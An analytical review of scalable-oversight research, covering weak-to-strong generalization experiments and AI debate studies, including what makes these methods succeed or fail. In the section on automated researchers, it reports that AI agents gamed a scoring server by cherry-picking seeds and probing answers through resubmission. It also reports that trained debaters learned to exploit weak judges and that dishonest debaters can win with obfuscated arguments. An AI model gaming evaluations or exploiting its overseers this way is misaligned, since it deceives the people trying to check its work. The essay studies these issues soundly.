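| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, but sometimes above 40% when the models were closer in size | Higher, especially for large students, with a chain of intermediate models |
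| ChatGPT reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | 10 to 20 points higher, after extra training on the text of the conversations |

The student beat its teacher in nearly every setting, but by widely varying amounts. PGR rose with student size on the language tasks but fell on chess, which is why it helped on chess to use a chain of models, each labelling data for a slightly larger one. The same method gave only small improvements on language tasks and none on reward modelling.

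The confidence loss is a way of letting the student disagree with its teacher. For each example, the student's target is a mixture of the teacher's label and its own current answer:

target = (1 − α) × (teacher's label) + α × (student's answer, rounded to 0 or 1)

The weight α is usually 0.5. Suppose the teacher gives a statement a 30% chance of being true, and the student gives it 80%. The student's answer rounds to 1, so the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. The student is trained to rate the statement as probably true, although the teacher rated it as probably false. This is an improvement only if the student tends to be right when the two disagree.

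For the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made smaller students slightly worse. Lang and colleagues later got more uneven results with publicly available models. On a dataset of yes-or-no reading questions, with GPT-2 as teacher, the confidence loss lowered the student's accuracy from 65.9% to 62.2%, which is below the teacher's 64.9% and gives a PGR of −11%. With the better teacher, it raised PGR on the same dataset from 18% to 33%. This is the reverse of what the original experiments would suggest, since there the method helped most when the gap between teacher and student was large. A 14-billion-parameter student may be too weak to benefit from relying on its own predictions, but the same student did benefit from the method on the science questions.

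OpenAI's researchers took some care to avoid misleading themselves. During development they compared methods against the correct labels many times, which no overseer of a superhuman model could do, and this can lead researchers to choose methods that happen to suit the test. They therefore held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks while they worked on their methods. They also did not count one of their better results. Stopping training when accuracy was highest raised PGR by about 5 points on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks. Combined with the extra training on conversations, this brought PGR on reward modelling to between 30% and 40%. But finding the right moment to stop requires the correct labels, so they called it cheating and used the result only to show how much room there was for improvement.

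### Two disanalogies that flatter the method

The researchers named two specific differences between their experiment and its target.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" calls one difference between its experiment and human supervision of future models "imitation saliency". Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, since they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. A student could then easily learn to answer as its human supervisor would, errors included. The students in the experiment had no particular reason to be good at predicting a small language model's mistakes, which according to the paper "may inflate generalization performance today".

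The other is "pretraining leakage". The students' original training data contained a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks, and very likely included simple science questions in some form. No such text exists for abilities that people don't have. A superhuman model might acquire those abilities by trial and error, and they might be harder to draw out with a few flawed labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues acknowledged that this too could make their results overly optimistic.

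Both disanalogies make the experiment an easy toy, so its successes are weaker evidence than they look and its failures are stronger evidence.

The researchers drew two conclusions from the same analogy. The hopeful one was that strong models often generalize beyond weak supervision, and that simple methods can greatly improve the effect. The pessimistic one was that the usual way of training chatbots on human judgements will probably scale poorly to superhuman models unless researchers find something better. Given the disanalogies they describe, the pessimistic conclusion is better supported. If simple fine-tuning recovers only a tenth of the gap on reward modelling under favourable conditions, there is little reason to expect it to do better under less favourable ones.

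The two conclusions are compatible, though, because the pessimistic one is about simple fine-tuning and the hopeful one is that better methods are within reach. The researchers called their methods proofs of concept and did not recommend using them. Other differences may also work in the method's favour. PGR rose with the size of the student on the language tasks, and if that continued, a superhuman student would be easier to teach than GPT-4. The chess results showed the opposite trend, and it is not clear whether a superhuman model would behave more like the students in the language tasks or those in chess.

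The researchers were less generous to earlier work. They wrote that research directly addressing the problem of superhuman models had been "restricted to primarily theoretical frameworks and toy problems", citing the original 2018 proposal for debate among other works. Their own experiment used real language models and standard datasets, so it was less of a toy in those respects. But it still used a small language model in place of a person, and tasks that people can do in place of tasks that they can't. The researchers presented their design as removing one of the main disanalogies in earlier work, and said that making the experiment more like its target should be a priority. They suggested, among other things, having schoolchildren of about eight or nine supervise the strongest available models, to check whether human mistakes have the same effect as a small model's.

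They also tried to reduce the leakage problem by using as the student an image model that had learned from pictures without category labels, so its original training had never included naming what is in a picture. The teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The student did much better than AlexNet, which makes it less likely that the whole effect comes from leakage. This is limited evidence, though, because the categories were ordinary objects plainly visible in photographs, and an ability beyond human understanding might not be so prominent in the training data.

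Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied how much weak-to-strong generalization depends on pre-training. They tested hundreds of partly trained versions of two families of language models. The students began to surpass their teachers only later in pre-training, and the change was fairly sudden. Success also correlated with how well a linear direction in the model's activations represented the relevant concept.

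They proved something similar for a simple mathematical model, in which learning means turning a direction until it points at the correct one. A student that starts close enough to the correct direction improves up to a limit set by the teacher's bias. In a space with many dimensions, a student that starts in a random direction is almost at right angles to the correct one and learns almost nothing. It would fail even with correct labels, so the weak teacher is not the cause of this failure.

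Weak-to-strong generalization can occur without original training. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyses networks built on random features, which have no such training. In these networks, the student's error can shrink roughly as the square of the teacher's, provided that certain components of the correct function are small compared with the teacher's error. Yao and colleagues accept that the effect can occur in such cases but argue that original training is what matters in practice for language models. If they are right, the worry about leakage becomes more important. The method can draw out only what a model has already come close to learning, and nobody knows whether that will include the things people can't judge.

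### When students do worse than their teachers

The 2023 experiment was also easy in that the researchers trained and tested both the teacher and the student on examples from the same source. A human overseer may have to label things that are unfamiliar as well as difficult. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) mentions a radiologist who is used to one kind of scanner and has to read images from another.

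To imitate this, they trained the teacher on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with one of 19 kinds of corruption. The student did worse than its teacher for 11 of the 19. On uncorrupted photographs, the same procedure gave a positive PGR, meaning that the student did better than its teacher.

The earlier success with AlexNet also used a standard collection of photographs. The only new element is a teacher facing inputs beyond its competence, which is a feature of the target setting. Objecting that the corruptions are artificial, like the added "Banana" in the CCS critique, would therefore require assuming that real overseers will meet nothing as unfamiliar to them as these corruptions were to the teacher. That seems optimistic for people supervising a superhuman system.

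*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) examines a subtler mismatch. In photographs, cows are usually in pastures and camels in deserts, so a weak teacher may rely partly on the background. Photographs that break the pattern, such as a cow on sand, form a minority group. Let η₁ be the minority group's share of the examples the teacher learned from, and η₂ its share of the examples the teacher labels for the student.

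In their mathematical model, the student always beats the teacher if η₁ and η₂ are equal and there are enough labelled examples. If they differ, the student can fail even with unlimited examples, and the gain tends to shrink as (η₂ − η₁)² grows. If 5% of the teacher's photographs and 50% of the student's break the pattern, (η₂ − η₁)² is about 0.2. It is somewhat surprising that a balanced set of examples would reduce the gain, because researchers normally regard one as an improvement, but here it gives the student many labels of the kind that the teacher gets wrong. Experiments on several image datasets and ten pairs of models agreed with the theory.

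In the standard design, researchers often split one dataset at random and train the teacher on one half and the student on the other. The random split makes η₁ and η₂ almost equal. An overseer has no guarantee that they will be, because nobody can draw a random sample of future problems.

Some researchers have tried to get around bad labels by having the strong model correct them before training. They give it examples with the weak teacher's answers, from which it infers the kind of task and generates new answers. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) show in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that, under certain assumptions, this procedure can never reach the correct answers, however much data there is.

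In Somerstep and colleagues' model, a language model has learned several "concepts", or ways of responding, and the weak labels are supposed to indicate which one people want. Because the labels are imperfect, the language model always assigns some probability to the wrong concepts. Suppose that, after seeing a prompt full of weak examples, it chooses a wrong concept 20% of the time. Then 20% of the corrected answers it produces will come from wrong concepts, and collecting more of them won't change that percentage. Training directly on the weak labels also leaves an error that more data cannot remove. Somerstep and colleagues describe an idealized procedure that reaches the correct answers, but they say it may be impractical for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning. The procedure is meant to show that the information needed to reach those answers is available, and that existing methods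 waste some of it.

These studies are themselves toys. The theoretical ones assume linear models or a fixed list of concepts, and much of the experimental work uses small sets of images. They also contain favourable results. Jeon and colleagues use several weak teachers and let the student learn how much weight to give each. The student usually gave the most weight to the best teacher without being told which it was, and the method beat the alternatives by more than 30% on unfamiliar data. Liu and colleagues retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about, which also helped consistently. Anyone who discounts the failures because image benchmarks are too simple has to discount these remedies too.

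Even on familiar data, the gap remained in mid-2026. *Trust Functions* (2026), which proposes a way to learn when to trust the weak teacher, describes a persistent difference between students trained on weak labels and students trained on correct ones. By then, however, a team of AI agents had nearly closed the gap on one dataset.

### From 0.23 to 0.97

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes giving the problem to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent could propose ideas, write code and train models in an isolated environment. The agents shared their findings on a forum and sent their predictions to a server, which returned a PGR.

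The models were small, with 0.5 billion parameters in the teacher and 4 billion in the student, so each training run took less than two hours. The main task, judging which of two chatbot replies was better, resembles reward modelling, on which simple fine-tuning had done badly in 2023. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

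Giving each agent a different starting direction helped, even when the direction was vague. Without this, the agents soon converged on similar ideas. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's shorter summary of the work, reports that they still reached almost three times the human score.

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, was built on CCS. It trained a CCS probe on the strong model's activations and gave more weight to examples on which the probe and the weak teacher agreed. It also showed the student each pair of replies in both orders and rewarded consistent judgements. The weak teacher's labels determined which of the probe's two groups of answers meant "yes", since they were right more often than not. The labels may also help protect against the failure in the banana test, because a probe that had found an irrelevant feature would agree with the teacher only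 about half the time. It is unclear whether CCS was essential to the result, since the method had several other parts.

The 0.97 should be discounted more than the 2023 figures because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked. As the researchers acknowledge, this in effect made the test set part of the development process. OpenAI's team had held back a model and half of its language tasks to avoid this problem.

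Some agents exploited the arrangement. One strategy was to train many models that differed only in their random starting point, or "seed", keep the one with the best score, use it to train the next generation, and repeat. Suppose, for illustration, that the gap between teacher and ceiling is 20 points of accuracy, and luck alone typically moves a student's score up or down by 2 points. The best of 20 seeds will be nearly 4 points above average, which adds about 0.19 to the PGR without any improvement in the method.

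The agents also found ways to avoid the problem altogether:

- On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it had no need of the teacher.
- On code, agents wrote tests and ran the programs they were supposed to be judging. They also worked out which programs came from the same language model and which models were more often right.
- Some changed a single prediction, resubmitted, and checked whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer to that question.

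None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used them, and the researchers used only the chat task for the main search because it was harder to exploit. Limiting the number of submissions did not help much unless the limit was only about ten for hundreds of hours of work.

The researchers therefore took two of the agents' methods and applied them to mathematics and code, which the agents had not used to develop them. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about twice the best human-tuned result for code. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained judgements, which were much poorer for code than for mathematics.

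These figures are better evidence than the 0.97, because nobody had selected the methods for doing well on those tasks, but they still come from the same pair of small models. The researchers warn that methods that work on small models may not work on large ones. They also warn of the reverse, since ideas involving reinforcement learning or examples in the prompt mostly failed on the small models but might succeed on more capable ones. A search that keeps whatever raises the score on a 4-billion-parameter student will discard those ideas early.

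### The test on Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's own training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. Their best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation, which was within the range of chance. (This figure is not a PGR, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.)

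Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' "most effective method", but its technical account describes the method as one of the top-performing ideas and identifies it as "EM posterior". EM posterior had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, well below both 0.97 and the 0.93 of the method that used CCS. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* followed the summary and reported that the effect of the winning method had disappeared in production.

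The technical account is probably the accurate one, because it names the method and its explanation of the failure fits how that method works. EM posterior first asks the untrained strong model which reply is better, using several wordings and both orders of the replies, and measures how strongly the model favours one. It then estimates how reliable the weak teacher is on each kind of example and combines the two models' judgements using Bayes' theorem.

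Suppose the strong model gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, which is odds of 4 to 1, but the teacher prefers B. On examples like this, suppose the teacher chooses B 60% of the time when B is better and 30% of the time when A is better. The odds for A fall to 4 × 0.3/0.6 = 2 to 1, so A is still more likely to be better and the method corrects the teacher's label. If the strong model has no preference, the odds start at 1 to 1 and fall to 1 to 2, so the method keeps the teacher's label. On the production data, the strong model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels, so the student got nearly the same labels as it would have without the method.

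If the method tested in production was EM posterior, the agents' best method has never been tested there. Citing the result as proof that the 0.97 was an illusion goes beyond the evidence, and so does assuming that the best method would have done better.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that the trial failed because of how they elicited the strong model's preferences, not because of a fundamental limitation. They had asked it for a single letter, A or B. Letting it reason first, or comparing the probabilities it gave to the full replies, might have produced clearer preferences. Others can test this specific explanation, which makes it a better reply than calling the trial preliminary. It also has some independent support. Internal Coherence Maximization, the label-free method that followed CCS, had produced an assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet that on average matched one trained with human labels.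 The model evidently has usable judgements about helpfulness that a suitable method can elicit.

However, the researchers also warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data on which the agents developed them, and that a method will transfer only if those features are present again. This warning fits the same facts. EM posterior needs a strong model that has clear preferences before any training. The small models had such preferences on the chat task, but Sonnet 4 did not when asked for a single letter.

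One of the toy results had already pointed to this weakness. The method that failed on code also relied on the strong model's untrained judgements, and it failed where those judgements were poor. Anyone who dismissed that result because it came from a 4-billion-parameter model would have missed the best available hint about what would go wrong in production. Small scale alone need not prevent a result from transferring to larger models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that agents' methods for other problems still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

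If the trouble was elicitation, EM posterior should work better on Sonnet 4 once the model can reason before it answers. If the method depended on a peculiarity of the original setting, clearer preferences should make little difference. Even if the elicitation explanation is correct, an overseer couldn't tell whether the model's clear preferences were correct on a task that people can't judge. Anthropic's researchers knew that the method had failed because they had an evaluation to compare it with.

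## Debate before a weaker judge

If an overseer has no trusted evaluation to check an AI system's answer against, they could ask a second system to look for mistakes in the answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) turned this idea into a training method in *AI safety via debate*.

Two AI agents each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most useful true information, and that agent wins and the other loses. Training favours whatever strategy wins, which will be honesty if, as the proposal assumes, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

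Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare all the merits of both places, because each debater picks the best objection to the other's last statement. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a novice who can't evaluate an expert's moves can still count the score after two experts have played each other.

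### Perfect players and a few pixels

The proposal's theoretical support comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with H, a program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, q. Longer debates let the same limited judge settle harder problems:

| What the judge does | Formula | Class of problems |
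|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | H(q) | P |
| Checks one agent's claim x | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Hears Alice's claim x and Bob's reply y | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| Hears a debate whose length can grow with the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

The symbol ∃x means "there is an x" and ∀y means "for every y", so in the third row Alice wins if she has a claim that holds up against every reply Bob could make. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

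For example, suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below one million. There are actually 78,498, far too many for the judge to count. Alice must also say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and since the two counts have to add up to her total, at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a half with a wrong count, Alice divides that half again, and after 20 rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add, subtract and check that one number.

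The argument assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that both debaters play perfectly, so Bob always knows which half is wrong. Irving and colleagues described the results only as analogies.

They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a neural network trained to recognize handwritten digits from a few bright pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels chosen at random and 48.2% with four. Then two debaters, one honest and one lying, saw the whole image, each claimed a digit, and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, up to the same total. The honest debater won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four, although the liar could choose the most effective of the nine wrong digits. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge chose any wrong one, the honest debater's success rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels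 and 59.7% with four.

Neither the theory nor the experiment involves language, so the debaters can't mislead the judge with clever wording or appeal to a prejudice. The final evidence is also reliable, because a revealed pixel can't be false and anyone can check whether one number is prime. Many real disputes depend on weighing several pieces of weak evidence, or on concepts the judge doesn't understand. Irving and colleagues raised both problems and worried that people might believe whichever debater tells them what they already think. They did play an informal game with language, in which people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog and could each reveal one pixel. They found lying extremely difficult in this game, but left formal tests to others.

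The digit experiment also let the debaters see more than the judge, because the researchers could not easily make debaters who reasoned better. They described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more", and most later studies kept the substitution.

### Short arguments and hurried readers

The next tests used people and written English. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question about a story, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a tempting wrong one, and both supported their arguments with short quotations. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the story, not enough time to read it properly.

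On about half of the questions, judges who saw only the story were right 68.0% of the time, compared with 73.3% for those who also saw the quotations and 71.7% for those who saw both the quotations and the arguments. The order was the same on the remaining questions. The quotations helped, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. Parrish and colleagues suggested that the arguments might not have helped because the writers had not responded to each other.

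Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a second round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They kept the 16 best judges from a pilot study and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. These judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations alone, 72.8% after also reading the arguments, and 72.2% after reading the counter-arguments. These differences were not statistically significant. The judges could also abstain, and did so about 7–8% of the time.

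Both studies used a demanding comparison, testing whether arguments help a judge who already has the relevant quotations and some time with the source. The later favourable studies compared debate with baselines that gave the judge much less information.

### Judges who cannot see the story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used the same kind of question but let the judges see only short quotations from the story, which the debaters chose. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debating team. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

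Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The debates were also shorter and on average revealed only 3.5% of the story. But debate lost its advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human experts: judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was a poor debater, often repeating quotations it had already used. It was even worse at deceiving judges, who were right in 87% of consultancies when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one.

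Michael and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 might be too weak for debate to matter yet, or that they had not put enough work into its instructions. The second explanation is under-elicitation, and the next major study offered some support for it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo, a newer version of the model, write 16 drafts of each argument and kept the most persuasive. The debates had three rounds, and a program marked which quotations really came from the story, which the judges again could not read.

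| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Judges also became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. This matters because the systems that debate is meant to oversee will presumably be very persuasive.

Khan and colleagues described their judges as having less information than the debaters but being "otherwise as capable". Debate can easily make up for this gap, because a judge who hasn't read a story can still understand the decisive sentence when a debater quotes it. Quoting lines from a proof wouldn't help a judge who can already see the whole proof but can't follow it.

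This case is relevant because an advanced AI system will also know facts that its overseers don't, but it may not be able to quote a source for them. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its own answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to tell.

### Nine tasks, four model judges

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate both with and without information hidden from the judge. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, general knowledge and questions about images. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were language models that were equally capable or weaker. In three of the tasks the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, while in the other six everyone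 had the same information.

Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. The researchers acknowledged that this is an easy comparison to win, because the consultant spends half its time arguing for wrong answers. The same caution applies to the 84% against 74% that Michael and colleagues reported. A harder comparison is with the judge answering alone:

| Judge | Hidden article | Text tasks with nothing hidden |
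|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better with debate | Worse with debate |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same as the debaters | Better | Worse |

Debate made no significant difference on the image questions, where only Gemini 1.5 Pro could serve as judge. On questions that came with an article, every judge did best by just reading the article.

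Another part of the study gives a better reason for optimism. In practice, an AI system would argue for the answer it prefers, not one a researcher assigns. When a lone consultant chose its own answer, the judge was about as likely to believe it when it was wrong as when it was right, so training on these verdicts could reinforce the consultant's mistakes. With an opponent present, the judge caught many more of the wrong answers, but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones.

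### Explaining the early failures

Debate helped the judges in Michael and colleagues' study but not those in Parrish and colleagues' study. Michael and colleagues gave three reasons for the difference: their debates had no fixed length, their judges could ask questions, and their judges could not read the story.

The first two explanations look weak. The researchers who proposed them ran debates that averaged 2.7 rounds, only slightly more than the two in the second Parrish study. They argue that debaters are more careful when another round is always possible, even if it rarely happens, but Khan and colleagues got good results with a fixed limit of three. Khan and colleagues also found that people judged no better when they could ask questions. Kenton and colleagues reduced the number of rounds from three to one and saw no significant effect. If debate can succeed with one round, having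 few rounds is a weak explanation for its failures.

Weak debaters probably don't explain Parrish and colleagues' unfavourable result either. They hired freelance writers, while Michael and colleagues recruited from a debating team, but two people who rated a sample of the freelancers' arguments and counter-arguments gave them an average above 7 out of 10. Khan and colleagues got a favourable result using language models that nobody had trained to debate.

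Hiding the story from the judge is a real difference between the successes and the failures. A defender who says that debate can't help people who can look things up themselves can discount the Parrish studies without discounting the later ones. But on this defence, the successes are evidence only that debate can convey facts to a judge who has no other access to them. The Parrish studies suggest that much of this effect may come from the quotations, and the main comparisons in the two favourable studies don't separate the effect of the quotations from that of the arguments.

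Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic about debate after their mixed results, for two reasons. They had not trained any debaters, although debate was proposed as a training method. They also suspected that their judges were at a disadvantage, because developers mostly tune language models to answer questions directly rather than assess debates.

Khan and colleagues did not train their debaters by reinforcement either, so the first reason also applies to the main favourable result with AI debaters. The second reason applies to both results too, but affects them differently. If ordinary tuning makes models bad at judging debates, debate succeeded in the hidden-article tasks despite a handicap, which makes those successes stronger evidence for debate and the failures weaker evidence against it. This is a legitimate reason to treat the two differently, provided the handicap is real. Researchers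 can test whether it is by training judges on debates and repeating the comparison.

The favourable results are also less convincing because the models in both studies had been trained in ways that encourage honesty. This training may make them unusually bad at defending a false answer, as GPT-4 was, and so make honest debaters look stronger than they would against a skilled liar. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues both mention this problem.

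Later researchers did train debaters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models by having them debate copies of themselves, which made judges more accurate. Their judges could not see the story, so the result addresses the objection about training but not the one about hidden text. Two projects in 2026 used reinforcement learning. In one, training against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, a Google DeepMind team that included Kenton found that debate training reduced such exploitation compared with a standard method that uses AI feedback.

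### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, one of debate's original proposers, described a more fundamental problem. They had people debate physics questions with counterintuitive answers, and found that a dishonest debater could win with a long argument that both sides knew reached a wrong conclusion, because neither could say which step was at fault. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

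In the prime-counting game, Bob can defeat Alice's false total only if he knows which half of the range contains the error. If he can't count the primes either, he has to guess. If Alice confines the error to one half each time, Bob must guess correctly 20 times in a row, and the chance of that is about one in a million. If he guesses wrong, the judge sees a claim that survived every challenge. Rejecting all long arguments that nobody can fully check wouldn't help, because some of them are correct.

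The favourable result came from a more artificial setting than the negative result that challenges it. It rests on the theory behind debate, which assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters will certainly not satisfy that assumption, and obfuscated arguments appear once it is dropped. The physics debates that produced the negative result could also be called a toy, because they were small and the organizers chose tricky questions to find the limits of debate.

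Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their debates. They acknowledge that their setting was very different, with quotations as evidence, judges who could ask questions, and easier subjects. A question about a short story can usually be answered from a few passages, so there is little room for an argument with a hundred steps. One would therefore expect few obfuscated arguments there whether or not they will be a problem in the target setting, so their absence is almost no evidence about that setting.

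Theorists have responded with new rules for debate. In "doubly-efficient" debate, an honest debater needs only a moderate amount of computation, and a dishonest one gains nothing from having exponentially more (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*). In "prover-estimator" debate, one side divides a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true, without having to find the exact flaw. The guarantee for this version assumes, roughly, that the honest side has an argument whose conclusion doesn't change when those estimates are slightly wrong. Nobody knows how many important questions have such arguments. These protocols make the original hope more plausible, but their guarantees are still theorems about idealized players and should be treated with the same caution as the 2018 theorem.

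### When the judge can see everything

Elasky and colleagues returned to tasks in which no information was hidden. A strong model, the "proposer", wrote a computer program or solved a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of that model, the "critic", could agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They compared this with a version of consultancy in which the proposer defended its own solution without a critic. This is a fairer baseline than the earlier ones, because no model had to argue for an answer it had assessed as wrong.

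The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The table shows how much the score changed when they added a critic, and how often each model could solve the problems alone.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solved alone | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points |
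| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions but remained significant. In all three successful pairs, the judges approved fewer wrong solutions, which is what an overseer most needs.

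The debater was better at the task than the judge in every pair, so a gap in general ability doesn't explain why two of them failed. Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the successful pairs from the other two. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. In the unsuccessful pairs, the critic and judge were about equally good at making that distinction, and judges checked less when there was a critic.

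They identified these conditions after seeing the results of only five pairs, and describe them as a hypothesis. It is still a better explanation than "the models were too weak", because anyone can measure both conditions for a new pair and predict the result. It also covers both the successes and the failures.

Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, and a single critique provided nearly all the benefit. This is further evidence that the early studies failed for reasons other than the length of their debates.

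In these tasks too, a critic can often support an objection with something the judge can check directly, such as an input that makes the program fail. This input plays the same role as the quotation in the story experiments and the pixel in the digit experiment. Evidence this decisive is rare in disputes about scientific strategy or policy.

### People and models as judges

Judges in the story experiments had no opinion before the debate started. Real overseers often will have one, and Irving and colleagues had worried about this from the start. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues tested debate with such judges, using statements about COVID-19 and climate change and recruiting both people with mainstream views and sceptics. Debate made the human judges more accurate. AI judges given human-like personas were more accurate than the people.

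In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues published *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a study with 507 participants. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic passenger aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. Participants chose the statement they believed, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. AI judges did the same.

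| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

With consultancy, people's accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

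The human result is encouraging but less impressive than a rise of 16 points suggests. Participants chose between two statements, so guessing would give 50%. They started below that and would have improved even by answering again at random. Their final accuracy of 57.6% was not far above chance, and its margin of error was about 10 points, based on a group size of about 92 inferred from the percentages. A separate group improved from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading the debates, before discussing them with each other. That suggests a real benefit, although the change was not significant after Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran.

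The AI judges' poor results also have a simple explanation. Most of the judges already knew the answers, probably from their training data, and a judge that is right 92% of the time has little to gain from a debate. To create more room for improvement, Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold a correct or an incorrect general belief about each topic. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1%, both significant. Claude Sonnet 4 became more entrenched, improving slightly when its assigned belief was correct and getting worse when it was incorrect. But a model instructed to believe something may not respond to evidence as a mistaken person would, and the instructions also told it to change its mind if the debate gave it good enough reasons. The title therefore draws too sharp a contrast between people and models.

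Even so, the October study gives reason for caution about using AI models in place of human judges, much as weak-to-strong experiments use small models in place of human teachers. The same debaters and questions can give different results with different judges. If AI judges are poor stand-ins for people, the mixed results of Kenton and colleagues on tasks with nothing hidden are weaker evidence about human oversight, but so are their clear successes with hidden articles, the gains that Elasky and colleagues found, and the 76% accuracy of Khan and colleagues' AI judges. A supporter of debate can't use the October study to dismiss only the mixed results.

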